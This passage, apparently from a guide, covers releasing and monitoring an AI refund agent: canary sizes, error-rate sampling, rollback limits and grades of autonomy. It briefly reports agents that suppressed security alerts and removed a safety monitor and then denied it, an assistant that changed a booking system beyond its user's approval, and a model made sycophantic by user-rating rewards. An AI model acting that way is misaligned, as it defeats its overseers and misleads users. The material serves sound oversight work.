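In the canary release, the agent decides 5% of requests, or 500 a month, without approval. The retailer should select customers at random and let the agent decide all their requests, so that no customer gets different answers to similar requests. Starting with refunds below $30 would be safer, but the retailer would learn nothing about larger ones.

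A canary is good for finding frequent failures. Suppose staff check all 500 decisions afterwards. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time will make about 25 errors and has less than a 5% chance of making 34 or more, so 34 is a reasonable stopping point. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time will reach 34 errors more than 99% of the time, but one that is wrong 7% of the time will reach it only about 60% of the time. If staff find 16 errors or fewer, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If they find 17 to 33, the retailer should keep the canary at its current size and collect more cases.

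Rare failures are much harder to find. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 requests, the chance that 500 requests contain at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The retailer needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure, which would take six months in this canary or nine days at full volume. It will therefore probably see its rarest failures only after full release, however long it runs the canary.

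Somebody also has to notice the failure. If staff stop checking the decisions and only one in five affected customers complains, the 39% falls to about 10%. Other failures come to light only after a one-week canary has ended. For example, a customer whose valid claim the agent refused may dispute the original payment with the bank several weeks later.

Even so, a canary release limits the cost of errors it doesn't catch. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time loses $2,500 a month if it handles 500 requests, compared with $50,000 if it handles all 10,000.

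### Raising the share

Some problems appear only at scale, so a small canary can't reveal them. Penda's slow responses came from many clinicians using the tool at the same time, and a trial with a few of them might not have shown the delays. The retailer should raise the share gradually, perhaps to 25% and then 50%, and include a busy period before it reaches 100%.

A larger release can also show whether better decisions lead to better outcomes. In the study by Korom and colleagues, doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients to test whether the tool made treatment less likely to fail. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool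 and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but plausible results ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may well help patients a little, but the trial didn't establish that it does.

The retailer can run a similar comparison by keeping staff in charge of a random share of requests during the wider release. It might find that the agent makes fewer errors than staff, but that customers the agent refuses are less likely to shop there again.

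### The GPT-4o withdrawal

An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, passed a small live trial, but OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and no release test measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

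The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial might not have helped, because it would have measured the same thing. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also used as one of its measures in live trials. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its canary by customer satisfaction, since customers are happy to receive refunds they aren't owed.

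OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and promising to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results were good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would announce subtle updates and their known limitations.

A later case, at Anthropic in spring 2026, suggests that the software around a model needs the same caution as the model itself. Users of Claude Code complained for about two months that its work had got worse. According to Willison (2026), they were right, and three faults in the surrounding software had caused the decline. One was a change on 26 March that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but instead cleared it at every later turn of the session. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

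Anthropic reports that the change passed automated tests and several human and automated code reviews. Staff missed the fault even when they tried the public version, because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. The retailer should take a cluster of similar complaints seriously even if every test passes, and should run only one change at a time in a canary.

### Limiting what the agent can do

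The retailer can also reduce the harm from each failure by limiting the agent's permissions. The refund agent needs to read the customer's order and request a payment to the original card, but it doesn't need to edit card details or delete orders. A key that allows almost anything can be disastrous, as PocketOS found.

Qi and colleagues include budgets for money, time and computing among an agent's basic constraints. In the canary, the retailer might cap refunds at $100 each, ten an hour and $1,500 a day in total. If a fraudster finds a message that makes the agent approve every claim, the retailer loses at most $1,500 a day until someone notices. The payment service has to enforce these caps, since the agent could ignore a limit that appears only in its prompt. Requests above a cap should go to staff, so that valid claims aren't refused when a faulty product causes a rush.

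Some actions are easy to make reversible. For example, the software can hold each refund for four hours, label the order "refund pending", and delay the confirmation email until the money is sent. Customers wait a little longer, but staff have time to cancel a bad batch.

### Signed evidence before a large refund

For refunds too large for the agent to pay alone, the retailer could require proof that certain facts are true. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a system in which the agent can plan freely but can't carry out designated high-risk actions itself. For a $400 refund it might work like this:

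1. The agent declares that it wants to refund $400 on order 5512. A separate program, the hub, gives this request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks the identity service to confirm the customer, the warehouse to confirm that the goods came back, and a manager to approve $400.
3. Each of them returns a statement with the request number and an expiry time, and signs it with a digital key that the agent doesn't have.
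4. The hub checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
5. If everything is in order, the hub makes the payment itself or gives the agent permission for that one payment. It records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

The kettle refund from the audit would have failed at step 4, because the agent had no proof of identity when it tried to pay. The agent also couldn't have reused last week's approval, because that approval would have had a different request number.

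Salfeld-Nebgen offers a working prototype but no measurements of how well it prevents harm, and he acknowledges its limits. The warehouse may sign for a parcel that contains a brick. A fact may change between the check and the payment, though a short expiry time reduces this risk. An agent could also split a forbidden action into permitted ones, for example by paying four refunds of $100, so the retailer needs a limit per order as well as per payment. Collecting the evidence takes time, which probably isn't worth it for a $12 refund.

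### What a rollback can't undo

Rolling back the software means restoring the previous version or returning the work to staff. This stops new mistakes but does not correct those already made. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, for example, users had already read several days of bad advice.

| What the refund agent did | What remains after the rollback | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Paid an invalid claim | The customer has the money | Ask for it back, or accept the loss |
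| Refused a valid claim | The customer may have gone to the bank or to a competitor | Reopen the claim and apologise |
| Promised a refund the policy doesn't allow | The customer has the promise in writing | Honour it, or explain the mistake |
| Sent one customer another's address | The recipient has seen it | Tell the person affected, and the regulator if the law requires it |
| Marked the wrong order as refunded | The stock and accounting systems have copied the error | Correct each system separately |
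| Paid everyone who used a certain phrase | Fraudsters know the phrase | Test every later version against it |

To make these repairs, the retailer needs a list of every case the faulty version decided, which it can get from the version numbers in the traces. One week at full volume produces about 2,300 cases, so the retailer should start with the largest payments and any cases in which the workflow disclosed personal data.

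Huo and colleagues recommend trying to correct a failing run before rolling back, for instance by asking the agent to reflect on its error and try again. This is sensible when the agent has only read records. After a payment, the software should check the provider's ledger before trying again, as in the timeout test. It should also check the ledger for any run that a rollback interrupts.

The retailer also has to prepare for a rollback by keeping the old prompt, tools and refund policy together and confirming that its supplier still offers the old model. During the canary, staff still decide 9,500 requests a month and can easily take back the other 500. After full release, the retailer may have moved most of them to other jobs, leaving too few to take over. It should keep enough trained people to handle at least the urgent claims, and rehearse the handover before it raises the agent's share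 to 100%. Any employee on duty should be able to pause the agent, but only the manager responsible for refunds should be able to restart it.

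## Monitoring after release

The refund agent's work keeps changing after it starts deciding all 10,000 requests a month. Customers ask about new products, the supplier may alter the model, and the retailer may rewrite its refund policy. Such changes can cause drift, meaning that earlier test results become a poor guide to the workflow's current performance.

Tuan and Sanyal object that monitoring helps only after harm has occurred. That is true for the first customers the agent fails, so monitoring can't replace testing. But nobody can write a test for a faulty kettle that hasn't gone on sale yet, and in such cases monitoring limits how many more customers the agent fails before the retailer notices.

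### What to watch

Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 for NIST AI 800-4, NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring. The first two workshops had 33 participants from US federal agencies and 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 participants from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Rao and colleagues sorted the material into six categories. The refund measures and frequencies in this table are illustrative.

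| Category | What it covers | A measure for the refund agent | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sampled decisions that are wrong | Monthly |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Share of requests that time out | Every few minutes |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good results from it | Share of refused customers who write back to ask why | Weekly |
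| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Payments that follow a message trying to override the agent's instructions | Every payment |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Payments without a recorded identity check | Every payment |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system's wider effects on people are good | Difference in refusal rates between customers who write in English and those who don't | Every three months |

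Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues think this may be a sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

Most of the NIST report lists unsolved problems. It draws on comments from workshop attendees and on papers published by June 2025, so it shows what practitioners worry about but not how common each problem is. Several of the problems would affect the retailer from its first week.

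Drift is one difficulty in monitoring a model after release. Participants asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and how far its performance should move before somebody investigates. Another difficulty is that logs are scattered. A single refund leaves records with the AI supplier, the payment provider, the email service and the warehouse, and practitioners find it hard to reconstruct what happened across separate systems like these. The retailer can make this easier by giving each request a number that every system records.

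Organisations also struggle to hire experts and train existing staff to oversee monitoring. One participant warned that a shortage of AI experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence." The retailer may be shorter of refund policy experts than of AI experts, because the people who know the policy well enough to assess the agent's decisions also handle its hardest disputes.

Nobody has settled how often to monitor. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" It is reasonable to base the frequency on how much harm can build up between checks. A program should examine every payment before it goes out, because money sent to the wrong person is hard to recover. A rise in ordinary errors from 2% to 4% costs the retailer $10,000 a month, which justifies a regular check but probably not a full-time team.

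### The monitoring loop

For the refund agent, monitoring could work like this:

1. Collect the trace of every request, along with the matching records from the payment provider, the email service and the warehouse.
2. Draw a random sample of the month's decisions, and pick out suspicious cases separately.
3. Find the right answer for each sampled case. An experienced employee decides the request from the records, without seeing what the agent decided.
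4. Compare the error rate with a baseline, such as the rate in the release test.
5. Alert a named person if the number of errors reaches a threshold set in advance.
6. Respond by sending more requests to staff, pausing the agent or rolling it back, and then repair the wrong decisions.
7. Add the failure to the sandbox tests, so that later versions have to pass it.

The handover from step 5 to step 6 can easily fail. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An alert doesn't protect customers if it goes to a shared inbox or to an analyst who has no authority to pause the agent.

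Some changes are visible before anyone has checked the sample. A program can track the share of requests the agent approves, the average refund and the mix of products across all 10,000 requests. If the agent normally approves 80%, chance alone will seldom move that figure by more than about one percentage point from one month to the next. A bigger jump means something has changed, but the agent's decisions may still be right. For example, if a batch of kettles is faulty, more customers deserve refunds.

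The retailer can also send the same 50 dummy requests through the live workflow every day, with the payments going to the fake service. Because the requests don't change, a falling score suggests a problem with the model, the prompt or the tools. If the score stays steady but errors rise in the live sample, the agent is probably receiving new kinds of request.

### When the right answer comes late

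Step 3 is often the hardest, because the right answer may not be available yet. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the correct labels for live cases often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The retailer can find a double payment in the ledger within seconds. It may take a week to learn that a returned parcel was empty, and a bank dispute can take several weeks. If a customer starts shopping elsewhere, the retailer may never learn why.

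In the meantime, the retailer can use substitutes, each of which misses some errors.

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments, because customers rarely complain about money they weren't owed |
| Reversals, where staff overturn a refusal on appeal | Refusals that a person judged to be wrong | Customers who never appeal |
| Corrections to an order or a refund amount | Mistakes in the records | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
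| Warehouse inspections | Refunds for goods that never came back | Claims that don't involve a return |

Neither of the first two substitutes detects bad approvals, so an agent that approved every request would do very well on both. Workshop participants raised a related problem, Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the retailer pays its refund manager a bonus for fewer complaints, the manager can earn it most easily by letting the agent approve more bad claims.

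Surveys have the opposite bias. One participant observed that customers tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. The number of complaints or bad ratings is therefore a poor measure of the error rate. A change in the number is more informative, provided customers can complain as easily as before. If the retailer puts its complaint form behind a login page, complaints will fall even if the agent gets worse.

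Late complaints can also make recent months look better than they were. On 1 July, customers have had months to complain about decisions from March but only days to complain about those from late June. The retailer should compare months by counting only the complaints it receives within 30 days of each decision, which means waiting until the end of July to judge June.

The monthly sample lets the retailer estimate how many mistakes the substitutes miss. If staff find errors in 2% of sampled decisions, the agent is making about 200 mistakes a month. If the retailer receives 20 justified complaints in that month, there are about ten mistakes for every complaint. The retailer should recalculate this ratio regularly, because a new product or a change in the agent's mistakes could alter it.

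### How many decisions to check

Suppose the agent normally gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and the retailer wants to know if the rate doubles. Staff check 200 random decisions a month and raise the alarm if they find eight or more errors. They would expect to find four errors in a normal month and eight after the rate doubles. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm in each case:

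P(at least 8 errors in 200 cases, given a 2% error rate) ≈ 5%

P(at least 8 errors in 200 cases, given a 4% error rate) ≈ 55%

So the retailer has little more than an even chance of noticing in the first month that errors have doubled. A bigger sample would improve that chance. The labour costs are based on six minutes per case at $40 an hour.

| Decisions checked | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of catching a rise from 2% to 4% | Chance of a false alarm | Labour |
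|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 55% | 5% | 20 hours, $800 |
| 400 | 13 | 81% | 6% | 40 hours, $1,600 |
| 600 | 18 | 92% | 6% | 60 hours, $2,400 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 98% | 5% | 100 hours, $4,000 |

A permanently larger sample may not be worthwhile on cost alone. When the error rate doubles, the alarm comes after an average of 1.8 months with 200 checks a month and 1.2 months with 400. The earlier alarm saves the retailer about $6,000 each time, but the extra checks cost $9,600 a year, so the error rate would have to double about twice a year to justify them.

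Checking in two stages is cheaper. Staff start with 200 decisions and stop if they find five errors or fewer. If they find six or more, they check another 400 from the same month and raise the alarm if the total reaches 18 errors. This catches 78% of doublings in the error rate and raises a false alarm in 4% of normal months. Staff need the second stage in about one normal month in five, so the average cost is around $1,140 a month. The extra cost pays for itself if errors double once a year.

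Another option is to pool three months of 200 checks into one test of 600. This has the same 92% chance of catching the rise and requires no extra labour, but the higher error rate will have cost the retailer $30,000 by then. Separate monthly alarms have a 91% chance of catching the rise over the same three months, and more than half the time they do so in the first month. However, they have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in three normal months, compared with 6% for the pooled test. The retailer can use both, since pooling might also reveal a smaller rise that no single month would show.

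All these figures depend on the baseline. If the true error rate was 3% from the start but the retailer's release test happened to show 2%, the simple alarm will go off in one normal month out of four. After a few such alarms, staff may stop taking them seriously. The retailer should update its baseline with the first few months of live samples, as long as the new figure still meets its release target. If the figure misses the target, updating the baseline would mean accepting a decline as normal.

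Random checks will still miss most rare failures, so the retailer should also run the audit's ledger checks and model judge on all 10,000 live requests.

### The 2025 faults in Claude

A decline can be hard to detect even for the company that makes the model. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

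| Fault | Began | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| A faulty configuration on some servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A software update exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | Around 25 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September |

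The first fault spread on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests among its servers. If a user's request went to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, although the share of requests affected was much smaller.

User reports led Anthropic to open an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. The company had been running benchmarks and trying changes on small canary groups, but neither revealed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the faults barely lowered its test scores, which were noisy anyway. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with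 that day's server change.

The faults would also have been hard to find by random sampling. A check of 200 random requests to Sonnet 4 in early August would have found, on average, only one or two that had gone to the wrong server, with a 20% chance of finding none. Some of the answers to those misrouted requests may also have been good. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the affected answers were, so the percentages show how widespread the faults were but not how much harm they did.

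Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The refund retailer does something similar on a smaller scale with its 50 daily dummy requests, which it needs because a model can get worse without a change in its name or version number. Results may also depend on where a company buys access. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

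The retailer should also keep a dated list of every change to the workflow and plot complaints on the same timeline. If refusals double on a Tuesday, staff can see straight away that somebody edited the prompt on Monday.

### When to test again

The Claude Code problems in spring 2026 show that even a small change can be harmful. Besides the memory fault described earlier, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers two deliberate changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, so the model reasoned less before answering. Tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and Anthropic thought the trade-off was fair. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

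On 16 April, after several weeks of testing had found no decline, Anthropic told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. During its investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions.

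The retailer already has to repeat the release test when it changes the model, the prompt or a tool. It should also repeat the test after several other changes.

| What changed | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier retires the old version | The whole release test |
| The prompt, settings or tools | A word limit, lower reasoning effort or a renamed date field | The whole release test |
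| The refund policy | Customers get 45 days instead of 30 | The whole release test, with corrected answers |
| The requests | The retailer starts selling in another country | Shadow mode and a release test on the new kind of request |
| The reviewers | Each employee has twice as many requests to approve | The check with planted errors |
| Confidence in the agent | A confirmed alarm, or one payment to the wrong person | The sandbox tests with the failure added, then the release test |
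| Nothing that anyone knows of | Six months have passed | A release test on recent requests |

Tuan and Sanyal take a similar view of changes to an agent, and tie their proposed approval certificate to one specific version.

Marking 650 fresh requests at six minutes each takes 65 hours, so the retailer can't run a full retest every time somebody rewords a sentence. It can instead release small edits together once a month. If the combined version fails, staff can remove the edits one at a time to find the cause, which is how Anthropic traced the drop to its word limit.

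The monthly samples can supply some of the fresh cases. Before anyone reads the results, the retailer randomly divides the 200 decisions into two halves. Staff study the errors in one half and use them to improve the agent. They only count the errors in the other half, and save those cases for the next release test.

### Monitors the agent can't switch off

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had suppressed security alerts during a coding task and that another had removed a safety monitor and then wrongly denied doing so (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). Monitors therefore have to be outside the agent's control.

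For the retailer, this means running the alarms on a separate system, under an account the agent can't use, and having a person approve any change to them. A refund agent has little reason to change the alarms, but a coding agent that maintains the retailer's software could remove one while tidying up a file.

The retailer also needs to notice if the monitoring stops, because a disconnected alarm looks the same as one with nothing to report. Each day, staff can compare the number of refunds in the log with the number in the payment provider's ledger. If the ledger lists 260 refunds and the log contains only 245, someone has to find the other 15. Staff can also send a forbidden dummy request through the workflow each week to confirm that the alarm still goes off.

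AI suppliers now offer some monitoring. OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, for example when the agent is about to make a destructive change. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The service also doesn't hold up each action while it checks, so a payment could go out before it is flagged. It is a useful extra layer, but a supplier is unlikely to know a workflow's specific rules, such as that the 30 days run from delivery.

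### Monitoring and logging duties in the EU

Some organisations in the European Union will have a legal duty to monitor their AI systems under the AI Act, which sets rules for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the high-risk uses. Software that screens a retailer's job applicants is probably high-risk, though the retailer's refund agent probably isn't.

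The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the legal text for deployers, the organisations that use such a system. They have to:

- monitor the system according to its instructions, and assign competent people with the authority to oversee it
- suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay
- report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider (the company responsible for the system) and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
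- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, say otherwise.

Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

Providers have a matching duty, called post-market monitoring, to track how their systems perform after sale. A regulation that took effect in July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

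The same regulation postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including the duties in Article 26, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The rules on post-market monitoring are in a different chapter of the Act, but they cover only high-risk systems. Because the rules defining those systems were also postponed, the monitoring rules will probably have little practical effect before these dates.

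A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from new obligations until its design changes significantly. A provider that replaces the model may therefore face a legal assessment as well as a technical one.

The extra time may be useful, because many companies don't seem ready. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* before the postponement. The article warns that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can test this in an afternoon by asking an employee to find the complete trace of one decision from five months ago.

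### The privacy cost of keeping traces

Traces are useful because they record requests in detail, but that detail also makes them sensitive. Customers asking for a refund may mention an illness, a divorce or a child's injury, and attach photos of their homes. After six months of requests, the retailer would have 60,000 traces, which staff could misuse and thieves could steal. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify someone even without names.

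Strict privacy rules can also slow repairs. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that users hadn't reported. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the problem. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating problems that users report, without weakening those protections.

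The retailer can reduce this conflict by letting programs check every trace while people read only a few. With 200 sampled decisions a month, staff would normally open about 1,200 of the 60,000 traces. The system could keep the rest locked unless a customer complains or an alarm goes off, and record the name of anyone who opens one.

The retailer could also keep some parts of a trace longer than others. It could delete customers' messages and photos after four months, by which time most disputes should have arrived, and keep the amounts, dates, rule applied and model version for longer. Deleting the messages sooner would protect customers better, but staff might then be unable to tell whether a disputed refusal was wrong. For a high-risk system, the retailer would first have to check whether the law requires it to keep the messages as part of the system's logs.

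Failures that the retailer adds to its sandbox tests need the most care, because a test case may stay in use for years. Staff should rewrite each case with invented details, then check that the faulty version of the agent still fails the test.

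## Matching verification to the trust granted

The retailer's refund manager might say she trusts the agent and mean either that she has good reason to believe its decisions are right or that she lets it pay refunds without asking anyone. If she confuses the two, she may give the agent more power and watch it less, without evidence for either change.

As the retailer gains confidence in an agent from its test results and its record on live requests, staff can check fewer individual refunds, because each check is less likely to find a mistake. But if the retailer gives the agent more authority, such as permission to pay $100 without approval, a mistake can do more damage before anyone steps in. The retailer therefore needs stronger evidence before it grants the permission and better monitoring afterwards.

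Both rules can apply on the same day. When the retailer raises the agent's limit from $30 to $100, its staff might read a tenth of small refunds instead of half, but only after a larger test and with a faster alarm in place. At PocketOS, by contrast, a stray key gave the coding agent authority that no evidence supported.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself what to do. An agent that plans its own research but can only read files has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

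An agent's autonomy is also separate from its ability, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weaker one may safely run unattended on a simple, narrow task. A better model alone therefore doesn't justify giving the refund agent more authority.

An organisation can also require fewer human approvals when it restricts where an agent can act. Singapore's Government Technology Agency first gave AI coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems, with no connections to outside tools. According to IMDA, the agency later let developers run agents in sandboxes where some commands needed no approval. The agents interrupted people less, and the sandbox limited the damage an unapproved command could do.

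### Four levels of authority

The table sets out four levels for the refund agent, with illustrative figures. As Huo and colleagues point out, there is no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is adequate, so each organisation has to use its own judgement.

| | Suggests | Drafts for approval | Acts within reversible limits | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Finds the relevant rule for an employee | Prepares a decision and payment for an employee to approve | Pays up to $100, after a four-hour hold | Pays any refund up to the order's value, at once |
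| Sandbox evidence | 100 ordinary requests | 300 varied cases, eight runs each, with injected faults | The full release test on 650 new requests, plus hostile messages | The release test for each kind of request, with a stricter error limit |
| Audit depth | Staff read a sample of answers | Staff read one trace from each of 150 cases | Programs check every trace, and staff read suspicious ones | The same, plus a review of the rules and code by someone outside the team |
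| Review rate | 100%, because staff make every decision | 100% before payment | 100% above $100, and a random 10% below it during the hold | A random 2% after payment, plus every flagged case |
| Monitoring | Corrections and complaints | Planted errors, to test the reviewers | Spending caps, ledger checks and a monthly error estimate | The same, plus an automatic pause and a manager on call |
| Grounds for demotion | Staff decide worse with the agent than without it | Staff miss most planted errors | A payment to the wrong person, an action that staff can't undo, or a confirmed rise in errors | Any serious failure, a confirmed rise in errors, or a new model that hasn't passed the release test |

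At the second level, the retailer relies on its reviewers at least as much as on the agent, and a 100% review rate doesn't mean they catch every mistake.

The third level works only if staff can undo what the agent does. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't put that customer back. The retailer should therefore try to reverse every permitted action in the sandbox before release.

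Assigning levels to individual actions makes more sense than assigning one level to the whole agent. The refund agent might look up orders on its own, pay $40 within reversible limits and only draft a decision on a $400 claim. Dayos, which sells AI automation software, does something similar with its internal IT requests. According to IMDA, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

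| Share of Dayos's requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the person who asked, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos puts its annual savings on software licences at $121,000, but IMDA's account of the case includes no error rate. Dayos's classification of access requests as fully reversible is also debatable. If the agent gives the wrong person access to payroll files, withdrawing it two weeks later doesn't undo the disclosure of any salaries that person has seen.

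Permissions can expire as well. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely, but its permission to edit them lasts for one session. It also asks the user again about a command they have already approved if a later version looks suspicious. The refund manager could likewise let the agent's higher Christmas limit expire in January unless she renews it.

### Where published schemes disagree

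Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead grades what the agent may do, from A0 (observe only) to A4 (act, and delegate limited authority to other agents). The retailer's four levels only roughly match these.

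| Retailer's level | Feng and colleagues | IMDA | A0–A4 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | A1 |
| Drafts for approval | Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | A2 |
| Acts within reversible limits | Approver | Agent operates, human approves | A3 |
| Acts alone | Observer | Agent operates, human observes | A3, or A4 if it can delegate |

The word "approval" causes the most confusion. At A2, a person must approve every action with real consequences. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the agent asks an "approver" only in specified risky situations, so that level is the second-highest of their five. A supplier that promises "human approval" could mean either, so the retailer should ask which payments would go through without a person approving them.

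Some schemes don't measure supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes in its comparison a scale that starts with a system performing a single automated task, moves up to one performing a range of tasks, and ends with one performing every task without oversight. On that scale, an agent that only issues refunds would rank near the bottom even if nobody checked its payments.

Official guidance mostly supports starting small. *Careful adoption of Agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, recommends increasing AI agents' access and independence in phases and withdrawing them after failures. It puts reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

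The guidance is less consistent about payments. IMDA lists them among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only above a set amount. According to AlgeriaTech, China's guidelines on agents place wire transfers in a category that needs active human confirmation. ASD wants prior approval for all high-impact actions and leaves organisations to decide which of their actions qualify. On the strictest reading, the refund agent could never progress beyond drafting. The four-hour hold is reasonable for small refunds, but it wouldn't satisfy a rule that required confirmation of every transfer.

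People also disagree about whether to require approval at all. *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of a June 2026 addendum from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, lets Australian government agencies keep a person either "in the loop", approving actions, or "on the loop", watching and ready to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) goes further and opposes any rule that people must approve every action, arguing that it would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue gives its argument some support.

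Another disagreement is over who decides when the agent should stop and ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is uncertain and regards this as an important kind of oversight. ASD insists that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. The retailer can do both. Its software should enforce the $100 limit regardless of the agent's judgment, and the agent should be free to refer a $20 claim to a person if it is uncertain.

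### What fewer checks cost

The retailer can estimate how much it would lose by reviewing fewer refunds:

monthly loss = cases × error rate × cost per error × share undetected

If reviewers see a share r of the refunds and catch a share d of the errors in them, the share of all errors that goes undetected is 1 − r × d.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, at $50 each. Without any review, the retailer loses $10,000. If staff review everything and catch 60% of the errors, it loses

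10,000 × 0.02 × $50 × 0.40 = $4,000

If staff review a random 10% and still catch 60% of the errors they see, they catch only 6% of all errors, and the loss is

10,000 × 0.02 × $50 × 0.94 = $9,400

To keep the loss at $4,000 with the lighter review, the agent's error rate would have to fall to

$4,000 / (10,000 × $50 × 0.94) ≈ 0.85%

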